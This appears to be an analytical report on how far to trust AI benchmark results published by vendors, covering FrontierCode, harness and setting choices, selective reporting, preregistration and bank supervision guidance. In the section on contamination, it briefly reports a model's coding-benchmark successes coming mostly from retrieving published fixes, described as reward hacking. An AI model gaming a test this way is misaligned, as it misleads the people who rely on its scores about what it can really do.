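Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has a private benchmark called FrontierCode. It addresses the gap METR found between code that passes a project's tests and code that the project's maintainers accept. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks that maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote for their own code, spending more than 40 hours on each task.

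The maintainers decided which faults would make them refuse a change, and a submission with any of these faults, called blockers, scores zero. Otherwise, the score is the weighted share of criteria the submission meets, including readability and style. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail if they detect the original problem.

One task asks for a single function that prints every warning. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, but the solution failed a blocker because a later change to where the function sends warnings would split the message between two places. A maintainer could reasonably object to this, but the repair would take very little time, and a score of zero makes the solution look as bad as code that doesn't work.

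Each task's writers tried to pass their own rubric with a lazy or incomplete solution. They also wrote a valid solution that differed from the original, to check that the rubric would accept it, and four more of varying quality, to check that their scores would differ. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement in accuracy over other benchmarks, but they describe it in one place as fewer wrong passes than SWE-Bench Pro and in another as fewer misclassifications of any kind.

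Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. Anthropic later reported that Fable 5 had reached about 30% on the hardest subset, compared with around 10% for the previous Opus model. The Cognition team first wondered whether the result was a bug. Its engineers then used Fable 5 for their own work, as they do with each new model, and agreed that it was much better. Silas Alberti, who leads research at Cognition, says "we trust no eval". Engineers can find problems in a day of real work that a benchmark misses, but they may judge a model more favorably if they have already seen an impressive score.

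### Renewing the tasks

In October, Cognition released a harder version with stricter grading. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that the new reference solutions change, on average, 89% more lines and 67% more files than those in version 1.1.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
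| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

The six models scored within eight points of each other on the old version and span almost 22 points on the new one. SWE-2, Cognition's own model, fell from third place to last. It may have been tuned too closely to the kind of tasks in version 1.1, or it may cope less well with large changes. Cognition published that drop against its commercial interest, which makes the new results somewhat easier to trust.

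A company can also tune its product to its benchmark without training on the tasks. Snowflake uses SnowPR both to improve its coding agent, Cortex Code, and to compare it with competitors' agents. Each time engineers keep a change because it raised the score, they fit the agent a little more closely to SnowPR's 65 tasks. The usual remedy is to keep a second set of tasks out of development and use it only for the final comparison.

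A product's success on its maker's own test can be hard to interpret. Cursor's Composer 2.5 came third on several independent benchmarks, behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but beat both on CursorBench when all three used Cursor's default settings, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor trained Composer to work in its own harness, so the lead may be real for people who use Cursor, but it is poor evidence of how the model would perform elsewhere. Cursor also has a stake in the comparison because it sells Composer, although Anthropic calls it an unusually neutral judge for offering models from every major developer.

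### Relevance and replication

Private tasks reduce contamination, which can be a large problem. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that 63% of one model's successes on a public coding benchmark came from retrieving the published fix. When Cursor blocked access to those sources, the model's score fell by 14 points. Agents can't find a fix online if the company never published it, though the company still has to remove it from the code's stored history.

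In an older, more ambiguous comparison, Scale Labs found that GPT-5's score on SWE-Bench Pro fell from 23.1% to 14.9% when the tasks came from private code, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 17.8%. Contamination could explain part of the drop, but the private tasks might also have been harder. Either way, the lower scores were probably the better guide for a company with similar code.

FrontierCode is less protected because its private tasks come from public projects. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, runs flagged for unfair use of the internet score zero. Epoch AI takes the FrontierCode scores on its site from Cognition, so a listing there doesn't mean anyone has repeated the test.

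This lack of replication is the main drawback for outsiders. They can't look for faulty tasks, as OpenAI did with SWE-Bench Pro, or check whether a competitor's model was tested with a fair harness. Specific Labs publishes one full task description, and Cognition lets model developers submit their models without seeing the tasks. Both steps help, but neither allows an independent audit of the whole benchmark.

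The company itself is in a much better position. It can inspect every failure, and it has a good reason to build a sound test because it suffers if it chooses the wrong model. That incentive is strongest for results it uses internally. Hebbia, Cursor and Cognition also sell products that run on these models, so a published result, especially one in a model's launch announcement, can advertise their products.

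A company can also check its benchmark against what happens when people use the model. Cursor runs controlled experiments on live traffic to catch changes that score well with a grader but work badly for developers. In one experiment, it removed a search tool from its agent and found that the tool mattered most for answering questions about large codebases. Jain reports that CursorBench rankings follow these live measures more closely than public benchmarks do. Cursor defines both the benchmark and the live measures, but the live measures come from developers' actual work. A firm with enough users can repeat the comparison whenever it changes its benchmark's tasks.

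## Results selected and reported by vendors

A firm that can't run its own tests often has to rely on figures from vendors, the companies that sell the models or products tested. A vendor can mislead buyers without publishing a false number by reporting only its best results, testing its model under better conditions than rivals had, building a benchmark that suits its product, or quoting a tester with a stake in the result.

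### Publishing only the best results

Suppose two models each take 20 benchmarks of 200 tasks, and both have a true pass rate of 60%. If their scores are independent, the difference between them on one benchmark has a standard error of about 4.9 percentage points. The largest of the 20 differences in a given model's favor will on average be about 1.9 standard errors, so either vendor can expect to find a benchmark on which its model leads by about 9 points.

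The vendor's best three results will have an average lead of about 7 points. If it publishes only those, readers will see a consistent advantage that doesn't exist. The average over all 20 would usually be within about 2 points of zero. There is also a 40% chance that at least one of the 20 leads would be statistically significant if tested on its own.

Larger benchmarks reduce the problem. With 2,000 tasks in each, the best of the 20 leads would average about 3 points. Repeating the published tests also helps, because a lead that came from noise will probably disappear. But it won't show that a vendor chose three tests on which its model really is better and left out the rest.

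OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a launch announcement from September 2026, calls the model "the best model for software engineering to date". Astra has the highest score in three of the announcement's six coding comparisons, and one of those three uses OpenAI's own unpublished tasks. OpenAI's table lists Astra at 67.0 on a coding index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis but has no score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 led that index with 70, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, though that score may not have been available when OpenAI prepared the table. OpenAI did publish scores showing Fable 5.1 ahead of Astra on Artificial Analysis's general index, 65.7 to 61.2.

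The choice of test can also reverse a finding. OpenAI reported that Astra made large gains over its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on OpenAI's own long-context test, in which a model must find the right passage among several similar ones in a very long text. The Next Web reports that Artificial Analysis found Astra worse than Sol at long-context reasoning and at banking support. Both results can be correct, since finding a passage is different from reasoning about it, but a bank would want to see both.

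Anthropic advertises Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, as "setting a new bar in coding, finance, and the sciences", but its benchmark table has no test devoted to finance. The omission probably wasn't meant to hide a weakness, because Fable 5.2 came first on Vals AI's Finance Agent v2.1. However, the top eight models on that benchmark were within 2.4 points of each other, so the result only weakly supports the claim of "a new bar" in finance.

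### Choosing the harness and settings

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games without instructions, in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation that maintains the benchmark, describes two sets of runs in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In its standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes, and Astra's best score was 62.7%. Astra scored 99.9% in a second harness, which used features of OpenAI's interface that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. That run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 in the standard harness.

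The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the second harness.

OpenAI published 99.9% for Astra beside 7.8% for Sol. It disclosed in a footnote that Astra used OpenAI's harness, but not that Sol used the standard one. The Next Web repeated the comparison in its launch coverage without mentioning the different harnesses. It later pointed out that the like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. OpenAI's table also lists 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, although that model cleared every level in a harness built by Nvidia.

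The 99.9% score may be the better guide to what a product built on Astra can do, because developers can use the features behind it. The standard harness is better for comparing models. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, similarly advises evaluators to mark all models in the same way, but allows different prompts and settings if the aim is to find out what each model can do. ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of score with clear labels.

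Vendors can also choose among settings after seeing the results. OpenAI says its scores are "the maximum at any effort". If six settings were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 3.5 points, the best of the six would exceed the true score by about 4.4 points on average. The effect was smaller for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra's score as 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's run at maximum effort. The later figure matches the run at the "high" setting, which happened to score highest.

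In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement and found that several other scores had changed after publication. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of very hard mathematics, fell from 87.8% to 78%, rose to 83%, and is now listed as 87.8% again. The percentages fit a test of 41 problems, so Fable 5.1 would have gone from 36 correct answers to 32, then 34, then back to 36. The initial drop of about ten percentage points would therefore be a difference of only four problems.

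OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the model version, the harness and the run, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Some changes helped its rivals, such as those that raised two Claude models' scores on a health benchmark. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at the data company Snorkel AI, considers last-minute changes normal but wants companies to report what changed.

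Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more critical. They noted that a company can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to get better marketing figures, and that OpenAI's technical report on Astra didn't give the number of items in the hallucination test. Without such details, outsiders can't tell whether a company reran a test to correct an error or to get a better score.

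### Winning a benchmark one has built

In July 2026, Samaya AI (2026) announced that its own system had beaten every model it tested on FrontierFinance (Samaya). The system scored 56% at half the cost of Claude Fable 5, the best general model, which scored 49.2%. A cheaper setting of Samaya's system scored 50.8% at a quarter of Fable 5's cost.

Samaya drew the benchmark from about 5,000 examples it had created over several years while designing its finance agents. A company that develops a product alongside such examples learns which sources to search and what its experts consider a complete answer. Its product can have an advantage on the benchmark even if nobody trained it on the test questions. Samaya didn't say in its announcement whether it kept the 220 published questions out of development.

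The harness could also explain Samaya's 6.8-point lead over Fable 5. In Samaya's earlier tests, adding finance tools raised GPT-5.5's score by 22.8 points and Claude Opus 4.8's by 12. The result is therefore better evidence that Samaya built an effective product than that its underlying models are better. An investment firm may care only about the product, but it would still need to know whether the lead extends to questions that Samaya didn't write.

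Samaya has published the tasks, rubrics, evaluation code and results. Outsiders can rerun the general models and check whether the criteria favour Samaya's style of answer, but they need access to its proprietary system to repeat the winning result.

A benchmark's builder doesn't always favour its own product. Cognition's coding model fell to last of the six models listed on the second version of the company's benchmark. Model ML, which sells AI software to financial firms, tested Fable 5.1 on its own Model ML Composite, which it calls "the leading benchmark for AI in financial services". It announced that Fable 5.1 led on financial reasoning, but that Gemini 3.7 Flash was better with multiple documents and GPT-5.6 Sol was better at building complex Excel models. Model ML offers Fable 5.1 to its customers, so its unfavourable findings about the model are more convincing than its praise.

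### Testers with a commercial interest

A tester may depend on a vendor for money, publicity or early access to models. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, when other models scored below 2%. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had funded the benchmark's development and had apparently instructed its maker, Epoch AI, not to disclose this until the day of the announcement. The funding doesn't make the score wrong, but readers couldn't consider it when judging the benchmark before it was disclosed.

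Two competing developers have used Hebbia's results in their marketing. OpenAI's *Hebbia’s deep research automates 90% of finance and legal work* reports 92% accuracy for Hebbia's system with o1 and 68% for a standard system that retrieves passages from documents and passes them to a model. The comparison is between whole systems, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from o1. The benchmark is unnamed, and its tasks haven't been published.

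When GPT-5 came out, Hebbia described itself as OpenAI's "leading research partner for financial analysis" and reported that the model set a record for "insightfulness", a measure Hebbia devised. In July 2026 Anthropic published a Hebbia researcher's finding that Fable 5 had produced the largest accuracy gain the researcher had measured.

These statements can all be true, because each new model may have been the best so far. Hebbia works with both developers, which gives it less reason to favour either one permanently. But it has a reason to praise each new model, since it sells a product that uses them. The developers then decide which findings to promote. Anthropic reported in its article that Fable 5 improved on the model it would replace, but not whether it beat OpenAI's latest model.

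Cursor, which Anthropic called an unusually neutral judge, now belongs to SpaceX, the owner of Grok's developer. SpaceX completed the $60 billion purchase on 14 August 2026, partly to compete with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Verdict. Cursor's praise for a Claude model now runs against its owner's interest, which makes it more credible, while a high score for Grok or Cursor's own models would need more checking. Gemini 4 Neon leads CursorBench 4.1, which gives no sign that Cursor favours its owner's models.

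Vendors select customer quotations as well as scores. Anthropic's sales page *Claude financial services* quotes an engineer who calls Fable 5 "the strongest finance-first model we've tested". In OpenAI's announcement, John Crepezzi of the trading firm Jane Street describes "a clear step forward in trading intuition evaluations" compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. Like IMC's statement about Fable 5, neither quotation comes with scores. A vendor could collect several sincere and enthusiastic quotations even if most early testers had been disappointed.

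### Reasons to trust vendors' results

Competitors can challenge vendors' figures, and some figures from rival vendors agree closely. OpenAI's launch table for Astra and Anthropic's for Fable 5.2 both include scores for Astra and Fable 5.1 on the same three benchmarks, and four of these six scores are identical. The other two differ. Anthropic gives Fable 5.1 65.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test, while OpenAI gives it 65.0%. On a test of scientific computing, Anthropic gives Astra 68.1%, while OpenAI gives its own model 64.6%. The identical scores aren't necessarily independent, because they may come from the same leaderboard or one company may have copied the other. But there is no sign that either company understated its rival's results.

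Both companies also publish comparisons they lose. Astra trails Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam in OpenAI's table. Fable 5.2 trails Gemini 4 Carbon by 51.4% to 53.9% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, in Anthropic's table. A vendor can still include a few losses and omit others, but these tables are more informative than a list of wins.

Customers such as Hebbia have their own reason to test models carefully, since choosing a bad one could lose them clients. They have less incentive to publish results that don't help them sell software.

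Before a launch, only the developer and the people it admits can test a model, so the first results come from people connected to the developer. Those results can still be useful evidence. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) describes a test of Fable 5 before its release. Fable 5 passed 65.5% of the software tasks on a single attempt (margin of error 6.2 points), and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 45.3% (margin of error 6.3 points).

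If those margins are 95% intervals, the lead is about 4.5 standard errors. If the two models were equally good, the chance of a lead that large in at least one of 20 tests would be less than 1 in 10,000. Publishing only the best result could therefore exaggerate Fable 5's improvement but couldn't plausibly have created it. Selection could much more easily produce a five-point lead on the same benchmark.

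### Independent runs and hidden tasks

An independent tester can run every model on the same benchmarks and publish all the results. Astra looked less impressive in this kind of testing than it did at launch. The Next Web reports that Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its general index, the same rounded score as Sol, at a 75% higher cost per task. Astra had become much better at avoiding false answers but worse at other things, so its overall score hardly changed.

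The choice of benchmarks affects the result even when no vendor has picked them to suit its model. For example, the Finance & Accounting Index from Artificial Analysis combines five tests. One is HLE-Diamond, a version of Humanity's Last Exam that covers many academic subjects, so a high score on the index could partly reflect general knowledge that an accountant would rarely use.

Independent runs also often disagree with other results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 100,000 published scores and found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark combinations. In 94 of 181 groups where several organisations had measured the same thing, their results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold. Some differences are probably noise, since the threshold is the same for small and large benchmarks. Others come from different settings,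 as in Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3.

The party that publishes a score may not have run the test. In June 2026, LLM Stats' *Finance Agent*, a page that collects scores from elsewhere, labelled all seven of its results self-reported and none verified. Its top score was 64.4% for Claude Opus 4.7. Vals AI's own leaderboard listed 64.37% for the model, so Anthropic had probably repeated a figure that Vals AI had measured.

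Independent testers can also keep their tasks hidden. Artificial Analysis added more private test sets to its index the day after it published its Astra results. The US standards institute NIST has started a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, but its first three tasks involve analysing images. A vendor can still publish only its good results from hidden tests.

### Naming benchmarks in advance and reporting methods

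Vendors can avoid selective publication by naming the benchmarks before running them and publishing every result. In the example with 20 benchmarks, readers would then see all the differences, which average near zero, instead of a 9-point lead. Medical researchers use a similar practice, called preregistration, to make it harder to hide failed trials. Reuel and colleagues found no link to a preregistration for any of the 635 benchmarks in their collection.

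Preregistration would work less well if a vendor could run the tests privately first and then register only the ones it had won. An outside body could prevent this by choosing the benchmarks, but it would need to keep replacing old ones. A vendor should also be able to add tests after the announcement, as long as it labels them as additions.

Reporting standards make selection easier to spot but don't prevent it. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a voluntary draft standard for choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. It is mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on this draft in its own guidance, which advises evaluators who adjust a test over several runs to record each change, the reason for it and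 its effect on the results. Such a record would have resolved most of the questions about Astra's changing scores.

The network's guidance leaves out several issues specific to agents, such as harness design, and refers readers to other documents for them. Those issues are central to most of the finance and migration tests that vendors now advertise.

Vendors report too little about how they test their models. Reuel and colleagues examined 180 combinations of model and benchmark for which both the developer and an outsider had published scores. The outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat a test, such as the limit on the length of an answer, and the developers' records contained none. This may understate what developers disclose, because a database can miss a setting explained in a footnote or technical report.

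Another NIST draft, released in August, sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design tests around their own goals, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). This could help a firm that can't find a relevant public result, though the firm would still have to write and grade the tasks.

### What bank supervisors expect

Banks have had rules of this kind for longer, because they already buy statistical models that estimate credit losses and other risks. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced guidance from 2011. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

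The regulators expect a bank to validate a vendor's product or have an outside party do so. The bank should understand the product's design, development data and performance, even if the vendor keeps some details secret. It should then keep comparing the product's outputs with actual outcomes. For a model that predicts loan defaults, this means checking later which borrowers defaulted. A vendor's score can be one piece of evidence, but it can't replace this work.

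However, a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing rapidly. Banks should use their existing risk management to choose suitable controls for them. The guidance would probably still cover a conventional program for predicting defaults that a language model wrote. The guidance also isn't binding, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may act against unsafe practices. CRA (2026), a consultancy, notes that the agencies plan to ask for information about generative and agentic AI, which could lead to more specific expectations.

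A bank could voluntarily apply the same approach to a language model. Before using one to read credit agreements, it could test the model on past agreements that its lawyers have already analysed. It could then have staff check a random sample of new answers each month and repeat the original test whenever the vendor changes the model.

### Questions to ask about one claim

The launch table in OpenAI's Astra announcement includes a test called "Internal Database Migration Tasks". Astra scored 63.9%, Fable 5.1 57.8%, Fable 5 50.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 42.7%.

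| Question | What the announcement provides |
|---|---|
| What did the models have to do? | Only the name of the test |
| How many tasks and attempts were there? | Neither number |
| Which harness and settings did each model use? | Best score at any effort; no harness for this test |
| Who built the test? | OpenAI |
| Which rivals are missing? | Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| What did the work cost? | No cost for this test |
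| Can an outsider repeat it? | Not without the tasks |

The number of tasks matters most for the comparison with Fable 5.1, which Astra leads by 6.1 points. If the scores are treated as separate samples, that lead would be less than one standard error with 100 tasks and almost three with 1,000. Astra's 21-point lead over Sol would be about three standard errors even with 100 tasks, so it is much less likely to be due to chance.

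The absence of rival models from OpenAI's results also matters. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on SWE Refactor Bench, so it was an obvious model to include in a test of migrations, but OpenAI may not have run it.

Vals AI's code migration benchmark gives some independent support to OpenAI's claim of a lead over Fable 5. Astra scored 67.7% there, and Fable 5's scores on modern languages and COBOL work out to about 55% overall. The gap of roughly 13 points is close to the 13.6 points in OpenAI's table. However, rewriting programs is a different task from moving a database, and the similar gaps could be a coincidence.

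On this evidence, Astra is probably better than Sol and Fable 5 at the kind of migration OpenAI tested, but its lead over Fable 5.1 is uncertain. A company choosing between Astra and Fable 5.1 would have to try both on a copy of its own database, then check that the migrated database kept every record and that the company's applications still worked.
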